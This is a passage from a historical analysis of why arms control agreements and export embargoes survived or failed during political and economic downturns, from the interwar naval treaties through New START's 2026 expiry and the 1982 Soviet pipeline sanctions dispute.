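Historians give four main explanations for the collapse: the Depression, the political power of Japan's army and navy, the unequal ratio, and the lack of any way to enforce the treaties.

Japan itself gave the ratio as its reason for leaving the treaty. The grievance was real, but Japan had accepted the ratio in 1922 and lived with it for twelve years, so something else must have made it harder to bear. The occupation of Manchuria is a good candidate because it made war with the United States more likely, and being held to 60 percent of the American fleet matters much more to a country that expects to use its navy. This case fits well with Powell's argument that states mind a rival's relative gains when force is usable.

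Military politics explains why nobody in Tokyo could restrain the navy as Katō Tomosaburō had in 1921. Katō was an admiral and navy minister with the standing to silence his own officers. His civilian successors faced a service that could appeal directly to the emperor, and after 1930 they also risked assassination. Wakatsuki Reijirō, who had led the delegation to London, defended the treaty in a speech in October 1933, then stopped because he realised he was probably marked to be killed. *Return to great power competition* says that the navy began a publicity campaign in the middle of that year to win back public opinion.

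Better enforcement might have exposed the *Mogami* cruisers sooner, but inspectors cannot stop a state from leaving the treaties with two years' notice. The only real sanction was the prospect that the United States would outbuild Japan, which was hard to believe in the early 1930s. Grew thought that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the Americans would never build even up to the treaty limits, and that the Depression had strengthened this belief. If he was right, the slump weakened the treaties by making retaliation look unlikely, so that, in repeated-game terms, Japan saw little to lose in a future without limits.

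The Depression mattered through this belief, Japanese anger over lost trade, and the American turn to shipbuilding for jobs. But it does not explain why naval officers opposed the limits in the 1920s or why the 1927 Geneva conference failed, since both came before it. Nor does it explain why Japan was the country that left. The United States suffered one of the deepest slumps and stayed within its limits, while Japan's economy had been recovering for about two years when it gave notice. Japan was also the poorest of the three naval powers and had the most to fear from the cost of a race, so on economic grounds alone it should have been the last to leave.

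## How did nuclear agreements fare as relations between Washington and Moscow rose and fell?

The naval powers could manage without inspectors because a battleship is hard to hide. The plutonium in an atomic bomb is small enough to hold in one hand, so when the United States and the Soviet Union began to discuss nuclear weapons in 1946, they argued from the start about how much each would let outsiders see.

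Washington and Moscow stopped talks or inspections several times over the next eighty years when political relations worsened. But they signed a treaty within ten months of the most dangerous downturn, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Economic downturns seem to have affected nuclear agreements less than they affected the naval treaties.

### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. An American advisory board, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading physicist, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Ownership would make checking easier, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what each country's plants were for.

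Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on June 14. The board had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. Governments would discuss enforcement only after the convention took effect, and the veto would stay.

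The two proposals asked different countries to take the first risk. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that under Baruch's plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, making each cut only after an agreed part of the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to scrap their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States was bringing its troops home from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army there. If one country went first and the other then cheated, the first would be worse off than with no agreement.

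The dispute over the veto had a similar basis. Most members of the United Nations sided with Washington in 1946, so Moscow could expect the Americans and their friends to control any penalty it could not veto.

The Soviet position softened a little. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov then suggested permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin approved, as documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. But the Soviet veto would have applied to any body under the Security Council, and Molotov and Stalin may only have wanted a more respectable alternative to Baruch's plan.

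The commission adopted the plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then needed Security Council approval, which Moscow could block, and by early 1947 it had failed.

Relations between the wartime allies worsened throughout 1946, but better relations might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Americans made no concessions on the main points either, and in July, while the commission was at work, they tested two bombs in the Pacific. The upheaval of those years may have helped the plan get a hearing. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes the argument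 that a sense of crisis in world politics can make otherwise unrealistic proposals acceptable.

### A ban on nuclear tests

By the late 1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, and governments turned to the smaller problem of testing. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which made testing unpopular in many countries. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva and stopped testing while they talked, without a signed agreement or agreed inspections.

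An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, which is how the Americans discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. An underground explosion may be detectable only as a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had agreed on a network of about 180 monitoring stations, but data from later American tests suggested that analysts using the network would mistake far more earthquakes for explosions than the experts had thought. American physicists also calculated that a cheater could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavern. Washington therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

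The governments spent years arguing about how many inspection visits to allow. In 1960 the Western side wanted 20 a year and Moscow offered 3. Moscow later withdrew its offer for a time, but by early 1963 it was back at 2 or 3, and Washington had come down to 7. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had told him 2 or 3 would be enough, and he felt cheated when Kennedy held out for more. The treaty was lost over a difference of four or five visits a year, but the dispute was also about what inspections would do. Khrushchev expected the inspectors to spy, and many American senators thought that even seven visits would let a cheater escape.

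The moratorium ended in a political downturn. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. On September 1 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and by early November it had exploded more than fifty bombs, including the largest ever. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still in Geneva. The Americans tested underground within two weeks but did not start a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962. Under the moratorium, a country that cheated could gain a head start of several months, and the only punishment was a return to testing, which Moscow wanted anyway.

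In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, while the other banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no inspections. Moscow rejected both. The missile crisis began two months later, after American planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a limited ban like the one in the second draft. The negotiators finished in less than two weeks, and the three governments signed the treaty on August 5.

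Since the terms had hardly changed, something else must have changed Khrushchev's mind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the missile crisis as evidence that very grave threats can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. The timing fits. But the Soviet Union had also finished a long series of tests at the end of 1962, so it gave up less by stopping. It had fallen out with China, which was working on its own bomb and denounced the treaty. And the negotiators had nearly five years of work to draw on. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to sign, but without a draft that neither side's generals strongly opposed, it might have produced only a better telephone line. (They did set up a "hotline" between the two capitals that June.)

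The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did not involve especially deep cooperation. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which Washington had insisted on inspectors. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

### Keeping the bomb from others

Washington and Moscow found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than on limits for themselves. Each new nuclear state would weaken them both, and governments that did not yet have the bomb would make most of the sacrifice.

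Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The main obstacle to agreeing the treaty was an American plan for a jointly manned NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, which Moscow thought would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. Washington dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty, even though the United States was then bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Diplomats call cooperating on one issue while quarrelling over others *compartmentalisation*.

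The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. In response, the US Senate put off approving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1969. The invasion also delayed talks on long-range missiles, which President Johnson had been about to announce, by more than a year.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, started meeting privately in London the following year. By 1977 the group had grown to fifteen and agreed on a list of items that its members would export only to buyers who accepted inspection.

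Nuclear suppliers also face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would like the others to hold back while it makes the sale. On nuclear exports, the Americans had more trouble with their allies than with Moscow. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear plants, including kinds that can produce bomb material, and went ahead over American objections. France had a contract to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, and withdrew only in 1978. Moscow, by contrast, warned Washington in August 1977 that Soviet satellites had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. American satellites confirmed this, and pressure from several governments stopped the test.

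After 1978, the nuclear suppliers did not meet as a group until 1991. Such a group would have counted as dead under the criteria in the study of 448 organisations, yet its members kept applying the guidelines. American and Soviet officials also held regular talks on proliferation in the 1980s, when they could agree on little else.

However, the shared interest in stopping proliferation did not always survive a political downturn. American law barred aid to countries that imported enrichment technology outside international inspection, as Pakistan had done. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan at the end of 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress waived the ban and the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion in aid. Pakistan continued its programme and tested its first bombs in 1998. Superpower rivalry therefore harmed the effort against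 proliferation, mainly by giving Washington a reason to overlook Pakistan's programme.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The early 1970s were the best years of the Cold War for arms control. In 1972 Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences and froze the number of their missile launchers, relying on satellites to verify compliance. They also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or possessing such weapons. Satellites were of little help in verifying that ban, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

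President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for germ weapons and could accept a ban without verification. Soviet leaders judged the weapons differently, and within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention they had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

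In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme only in 1992. The violation began at the height of détente, the relaxation of Cold War tension, so good relations evidently do not prevent cheating that is easy to hide. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

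Governments tried in the 1990s to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching a determined cheater. Relations with Moscow were fairly good at the time. The difficulty lay in the technology, because technology that serves civilian and military users equally well may be hard to inspect in any political climate.

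### A treaty nobody ratified

In June 1979 President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 two years later. It also limited how many missiles could carry several warheads. Each side would again use satellites and listening posts to check that the other was complying.

After the invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. This was *linkage*, the practice of making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. He also restricted grain sales and kept American athletes out of the Moscow Olympics. But the treaty was already in trouble and might well have failed without the invasion. The revolution in Iran had deprived the United States of two listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests, critics said the terms favoured Moscow, and a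 few days before the invasion the Senate Armed Services Committee had adopted a report opposing the treaty.

Both governments kept to most of the SALT II treaty even though it was never ratified. Ronald Reagan had called it fatally flawed as a candidate, but as president he said he would not undercut it as long as Moscow did the same. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within the limits. Washington had reason to keep the limits because the Soviet Union had large missiles that could have carried more warheads than the treaty allowed, and factories ready to build more. Moscow could expect the Americans to add cruise missiles to their bombers if the limits ended.

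Neither side fully observed the limits. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers and never cut them to 2,250, as a ratified treaty would have required. The United States also accused it of testing a forbidden new missile and hiding test data. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded a limit by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985. The limits therefore lasted through the worst relations in twenty years and lapsed when relations were improving.

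### The walkout and the return

Talks on medium-range missiles broke down. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, which carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither side have any medium-range missiles. Moscow refused because it would have had to scrap missiles already in place in exchange for the United States giving up missiles it had not yet deployed.

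Relations grew much worse in 1983. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. The West German parliament approved the American missiles on November 22, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. In December Moscow also declined to set a date for resuming talks on long-range weapons. Formal negotiations did not start again until March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

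In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow had rejected Reagan's 1981 proposal but now accepted terms that went even further.

Reagan's supporters credit the deployment, because Moscow could now get American missiles removed in exchange for its own. This must be part of the explanation, but the first American missiles had been in Europe for more than a year when Gorbachev took office, and his predecessors had conceded nothing. Gorbachev also came to separate issues that they had tied together. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he would not agree on medium-range missiles unless Reagan also limited his planned missile defence system, but four months later he dropped that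 condition.

Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the summit's joint statement named the war. The same war had led Washington to shelve SALT II in 1980, but it did not prevent the INF Treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5.

The INF Treaty gave inspectors more access than any earlier agreement between the two countries. Each side could at first make twenty short-notice visits a year. Inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in the other country, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets in Utah, and watched what came out of the gates. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*,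 Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, and note that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI systems.

These inspections ended in 2001 because the negotiators had assumed that thirteen years from the treaty's start would be enough. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. They accused it publicly in 2014, and Russia denied the charge. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, partly because China was building many such missiles and had never been bound by any limit on them.

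### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit US and Russian nuclear arsenals. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers, and could own at most 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Satellites can count launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so the treaty let each side carry out up to eighteen inspections a year.

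New START survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years although relations were poor. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, when Washington wanted to resume inspections, Moscow closed its bases to them. It said that Western sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from travelling. In *New New START or New Finish?* (2022), the American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein wondered how anyone could carry out such inspections during a conventional war.

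On February 21, 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that the West was trying to defeat Russia strategically and had helped Ukraine attack bases for Russia's nuclear bombers, so it made no sense to show those bases to American inspectors. He also wanted the treaty to take account of British and French weapons. He may mainly have wanted to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine. But his worry about inspectors had some basis, since Ukrainian drones had struck a bomber base twice in December 2022. Coe and Vaynman found a similar worry in Iraq.

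When Russia suspended the treaty, it said it would keep to the numerical limits, and Washington responded to the suspension by no longer sending it data. The American government reported that Russia was probably near the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly at times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The suspension caused this uncertainty, because inspectors might otherwise have settled the question.

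In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ran out, without verification. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

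China helps explain why a treaty that survived the worst of the Ukraine crisis ended when the American and Russian presidents were on better terms. According to Gulf Today (2026), some American politicians argued that another year of limits would keep the United States from responding to China's build-up. A limit shared only with Russia is less useful to Washington when a third country is arming, even if relations with Moscow are good. Beijing refuses to join reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

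### Since the expiry

Moscow has blamed Washington for the lack of talks while setting conditions for them. In June 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said a full dialogue required, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that in September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday". Three weeks later Moscow still saw no basis for resuming them, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

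Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19. The three declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with Washington alone or among all three, as Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports.

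Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes a small agreement that might be possible now. Each of three presidents would pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did the same. No country would have to cut anything. The figures below come from his article, and the last column is the difference from 700.

| Country | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Date of figure | Room below 700 |
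|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | September 2022 | 41 |
| Russia | 540 | September 2022 | 160 |
| China | about 492 | 2025 | about 208 |
| China, if it loads every launcher | about 642 | 2025 | about 58 |

The American and Russian figures are four years old because the two countries have exchanged none since. The pledge would need no inspectors, since satellites can count launchers, but it would not limit warheads. Washington and Moscow could each add warheads to their existing missiles, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, has warned that Russia could do this faster. Lewis accepts these weaknesses to allow time for talks before the three countries commit to building more. The 1963 test ban was a similar compromise, reached by dropping the part that required inspectors.

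### When a crisis helped

In the Cuban missile crisis, the danger that frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev came from the nuclear weapons themselves, and each could reduce it only with the other's help. The crises over Berlin, Afghanistan and Ukraine gave one government a reason to withhold an arms agreement, either to punish the other or because it feared what the other's inspectors might learn.

Fear of nuclear war was not always enough to produce a treaty. In November 1983 a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials, and Reagan was shaken to learn of their alarm. He made a conciliatory speech in January 1984, and in July the two governments agreed to improve the hotline. Historians still dispute how real the danger was. Whatever the effect on Reagan, a treaty on missiles required a new Soviet leader. The test ban had not, perhaps because neither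 side had to destroy weapons or admit inspectors.

Crises also damaged some parts of an agreement more than others. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the ratification of SALT II, and the war in Ukraine stopped inspections under New START, but in both cases the two governments kept to most of the numerical limits for years. A president can observe a limit quietly, whereas ratification requires a public vote for a deal with a rival, and inspection brings the rival's officers onto military bases. But limits kept this way are less secure, because neither side can be sure of the other's numbers and a president can abandon the limits without anyone's approval.

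The effect of economic downturns is harder to find. The recession that followed the 1973 oil shock did not stop détente, and Reagan kept increasing military spending rapidly through the deep American recession of 1981 and 1982. The INF Treaty is the best case for an economic cause. The Soviet economy had been stagnating for years, and the price of oil, its main export, fell by about half in 1986. Gorbachev wanted a calmer world so that he could spend less on the military. But medium-range missiles were only a small part of that spending, and Moscow also had to pay to destroy its missiles and host inspectors.

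## Why did America's allies reject the 1982 pipeline embargo?

The United States had to bargain with the Soviet Union to limit Soviet missiles, but with its own allies to keep Western technology out of Soviet factories, because those allies could supply much of what American firms withheld. In 1982 the United States and its allies disagreed over equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. A political downturn had followed when Poland declared martial law in December 1981, and the Western economies were in recession.

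### A committee without a treaty

Western governments set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to agree on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Its members, Japan and most of the NATO countries, kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, such as advanced computers. Every member had to consent to adding an item, and to any exception that let a government license a particular sale of a listed item.

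Any CoCom member could keep an item off the embargo lists, so the lists covered only what the least willing member would accept. They were not backed by a treaty. Each government applied them through its own laws, and CoCom could not punish a government that ignored them. In 1957 Britain went against American wishes and dropped the stricter rules for trade with China, and most other members followed. The United States had more leverage while it was paying for Europe's recovery, because a 1951 law let it cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods. That aid had ended by the 1980s.

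Most pipeline equipment was not on CoCom's control lists. Hardt and Gold (1982) report in *Soviet Gas Pipeline* that France approved the sale of an electronic control system for the line without referring it to CoCom, arguing that the system was not strategic. To stop the pipeline, Washington therefore had to persuade its allies or act alone.

### The contracts and the American part

The pipeline was to run 4,650 kilometres from the Urengoi gas field to the Soviet Union's western border. Western banks would lend Moscow the money to buy European equipment, and Moscow would earn it back by selling gas for 25 years. In November 1981 the West German utility Ruhrgas signed for 10.5 billion cubic metres a year, and in January 1982 Gaz de France signed for 8 billion.

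Gas loses pressure as it flows, so the pipeline needed 41 compressor stations, driven by 125 turbines. AEG-Kanis of West Germany, Nuovo Pignone of Italy and John Brown of Britain would build the turbines. All three relied on General Electric, an American company, for the rotor, the spinning core of a turbine. Only one European firm, Alsthom-Atlantique in France, had a licence to make these rotors, and the Soviet Union had ordered 40 from it.

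### Two rounds of sanctions

On December 29, 1981, about two weeks after the Polish government began arresting leaders of the Solidarity trade union, Reagan suspended licences for selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, so General Electric could no longer export its rotors. The Europeans reportedly had five hours' warning (Nephew, 2019, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*). NATO had planned joint sanctions in case Soviet troops invaded Poland, but had no agreed response to a crackdown by Poland's own government. Many Europeans doubted that Moscow had ordered the crackdown.

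The first round of sanctions left a large gap because Alsthom could still make rotors. The State Department threatened to close the gap unless the allies made loans to Moscow more expensive. If they did, Washington would leave the existing pipeline contracts alone. Nephew reports that France would have supported limits on credit if the United States helped prop up the franc. The Defense Department opposed any such deal, and Reagan did not keep the promise about the franc.

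On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. He said the aim was reconciliation in Poland (Reagan Library, 1982). A firm that disobeyed could lose access to American goods and technology.

CIA analysts thought most European firms would have obeyed the embargo if their governments had not intervened, because they depended more on General Electric than on Moscow. But on July 22 France ordered its companies to deliver, and Britain did the same in early August under a 1980 law that protects British firms from foreign trade rules. Italy said its firms would honour their contracts. West Germany said it had no power to stop AEG-Kanis, and plainly hoped the company would deliver.

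To comply with the embargo, Dresser France's American parent told it to stop work on 21 compressors for the pipeline, but the French government ordered it to finish them under a 1959 law that allows the state to requisition a company's services. In August, three compressors left Le Havre on a French freighter. Washington barred Dresser France from receiving any American goods, services or technology. It later punished British, Italian and West German firms that also delivered, but by then it had narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment. On November 13, Reagan lifted both rounds of sanctions.

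In the model by Clayton and colleagues, firms make the final decision on whether to accept a hegemon's demand. But in 1982, allied governments overruled firms that were inclined to comply. The governments also followed one another's lead, which made it harder for any one of them to back down.

### What Europe stood to lose

The contracts for the compressor stations were worth about $1.5 billion. The figures below come from the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982).

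| Company | Amount at stake | Importance to the company |
|---|---|---|
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | $250 million | Nearly two years' sales; 2,900 employees |
| John Brown Engineering (Britain) | About $250 million | Bankruptcy and 1,700 jobs |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | $560 million | Up to a year and a half's sales |
| Alsthom-Atlantique (France) | $60 million | Less than 3 percent of a year's sales |

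AEG-Kanis's parent, AEG-Telefunken, employed 96,000 people and applied for protection from its creditors that August. The Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that the parent company might go bankrupt without the pipeline order. The CIA thought the company could not survive in its existing form even with the order, so the embargo would at most have worsened its difficulties.

The CIA estimated that only several tens of thousands of jobs were involved across all four countries. But many were in depressed industries and regions, and unemployment in most of these countries was at or near its highest since the 1930s. In July 1981 US Treasury Secretary Donald Regan dismissed much of the European complaint as "posturing", according to National Security Council minutes, while the trade representative, William Brock, spoke of desperate economic problems.

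The two sides also used different figures for Europe's dependence on Soviet gas. The CIA expected Soviet gas to make up nearly a quarter of Western Europe's gas supply by 1990, but only about 3 percent of its energy supply. American critics of the pipeline cited the first figure and Europeans cited the second. Neither figure measures how well a country could cope if Moscow stopped deliveries, which Keohane and Nye call vulnerability. West Germany claimed it could replace nearly all the Soviet gas with other fuels and Dutch gas held in reserve. The other buyers did not yet have comparable backup supplies.

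Europeans compared Soviet gas with Middle Eastern oil, which had become scarce and expensive twice in the 1970s. Washington offered coal and help with nuclear power as alternatives to the gas, but the deputy energy secretary, Kenneth Davis, told Reagan that these would take eight to ten years to achieve anything.

The recession explains only part of the resistance. Negotiations over the pipeline had begun in 1979, and the CIA thought Europe's main motive was to use less OPEC oil. Many Europeans also thought that trade made Moscow behave better. Margaret Thatcher was as hostile to the Soviet Union as Reagan was, yet she said it was wrong for one very powerful nation to stop existing contracts from being fulfilled. Jobs and sovereignty explain her position better than a softer view of Moscow does.

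In a formal protest, the European Community (1982) argued that a state may legally regulate people and goods on its own territory and its own nationals abroad, but that a French company does not become American by using an American design. The United States itself forbade its companies to take part in other countries' boycotts. Washington had also issued the new rules under the foreign policy section of its export law rather than the national security section, which made it harder to argue that the pipeline was a serious enough threat to justify them.

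### The grain that Washington kept selling

The Europeans also resented Reagan's decision to lift the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union. President Carter had blocked the sale of about 17 million tonnes of grain in January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, but Argentina and other exporters replaced much of it. Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, saying that farmers had been "unfairly singled out" (Reagan Library, 1981). Gutman reported in *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies* that NATO's secretary-general, Joseph Luns, said the decision had weakened the American position.

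Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the National Security Council that ending the grain embargo had freed three-quarters of American trade with the Soviet Union. He thought it inconsistent to press the Europeans to give up their own trade. A year later, and a month after Reagan widened the pipeline sanctions, his advisers discussed a new grain agreement. Even Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, the pipeline's leading opponent, said extending the old agreement would be inconsistent, according to the National Security Council (1982). Reagan nevertheless sought a one-year extension and offered to discuss additional sales.

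Reagan had a reasonable argument for treating grain sales and the pipeline differently. Moscow had to spend foreign currency on grain, whereas the pipeline would earn it about $5 billion a year by the early 1990s. He also said in a July 1982 statement (Reagan Library) that the grain embargo had failed because other countries sold Moscow grain instead. But the Europeans made a similar argument against the pipeline embargo, since they expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline with or without their turbines.

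The CIA agreed with them. It expected the first deliveries to begin on time in late 1984, because existing pipelines had spare capacity, and thought the sanctions would delay nearly full deliveries through the new line by about a year. Missing compressors also reduce the flow less than proportionally. The power a pipeline needs rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so half the power still moves about 79 percent of the gas.

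### Failure, or a way to stricter controls?

Nephew, who later worked on sanctions at the State Department, judges that the embargo failed. The pipeline opened in 1984. European firms signed $1.5 billion in new contracts with the Soviet Union in the six months after the dispute, while American exporters faced customers who feared another embargo. The sanctions also did not bring reconciliation in Poland, where Solidarity remained illegal until 1989.

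Reagan said the sanctions had served their purpose by producing an agreement with the allies. The allies had promised to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods and to coordinate their lending. A reporter objected that the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing", according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1982). The British and French foreign ministers described the lifting of the sanctions as an American decision rather than part of a bargain.

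His advisers were also divided. CIA director William Casey considered tighter CoCom restrictions a "tremendous achievement", according to minutes of the National Security Council (1982) from four days before the sanctions ended. Weinberger thought that only the pain of the sanctions had moved the allies, but he called most of the result "an agreement to consider an agreement" and said the CoCom promises were nothing new. Haig's successor, George Shultz, said the improvements to CoCom were already under way.

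The pipeline dispute may have given the allies a reason to speed up their work on CoCom, but it is hard to credit it with the stricter controls as a whole. In 1984 CoCom's members agreed on new rules for computers, software and telephone exchanges, and they later brought in military experts to advise on the lists. But they had already held a high-level meeting on tightening the controls in January 1982, five months before the sanctions reached European firms. By then a Soviet intelligence officer had also shown the French how much Western technology Moscow was stealing. Some of the later tightening followed the discovery that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

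### Who pays for denial

An embargo can benefit an alliance as a whole but hurt some of its members. Suppose denying a technology to a rival is worth 10 to the United States and costs its firms 1, while it is worth 2 to West Germany and costs German firms 4. Together the allies gain 12 and lose 5, but West Germany is worse off by 2 and has good reason to leave the embargo. If the United States paid West Germany 3, both would gain. In a boom, when laid-off workers could find other jobs, the German cost might be only 1, and no payment would be necessary.

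American officials considered something like this in 1981. The Pentagon had spent $265 million with Britain's Rolls-Royce in three years, and Weinberger thought it would be "very easy" to offer more contracts if Britain withheld compressors. But when Brock asked what the United States would pay in damages, Weinberger said damages were not the issue. The June 1982 rules offered European firms no compensation.

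Payment would not have removed every objection. A government that believes trade with a rival keeps the peace may see no benefit in denying it technology, and Mitterrand would probably have resented American authority over French factories however large the payment. American firms also lost business. General Electric lost the chance to export $175 million of rotors and other parts. Caterpillar was no longer allowed to export pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union, while Japan let its competitor Komatsu sell similar machines there. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige wanted all the new sanctions lifted, partly because he feared that Alsthom would take over General Electric's market.

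CoCom's unanimity rule kept the lists short, but it also meant that a government had agreed to each restriction before its firms lost any sales, and that competitors in other member countries had to give up the same business. Such a coalition is easier to keep together than one in which a single government chooses the target and other countries' firms lose most of the sales. American pressure on Dutch and Japanese makers of chip equipment has revived this problem. The June 1982 extension lasted less than five months. CoCom's members controlled exports together until March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

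## What happened when the United States and China used chips and rare earths as leverage?

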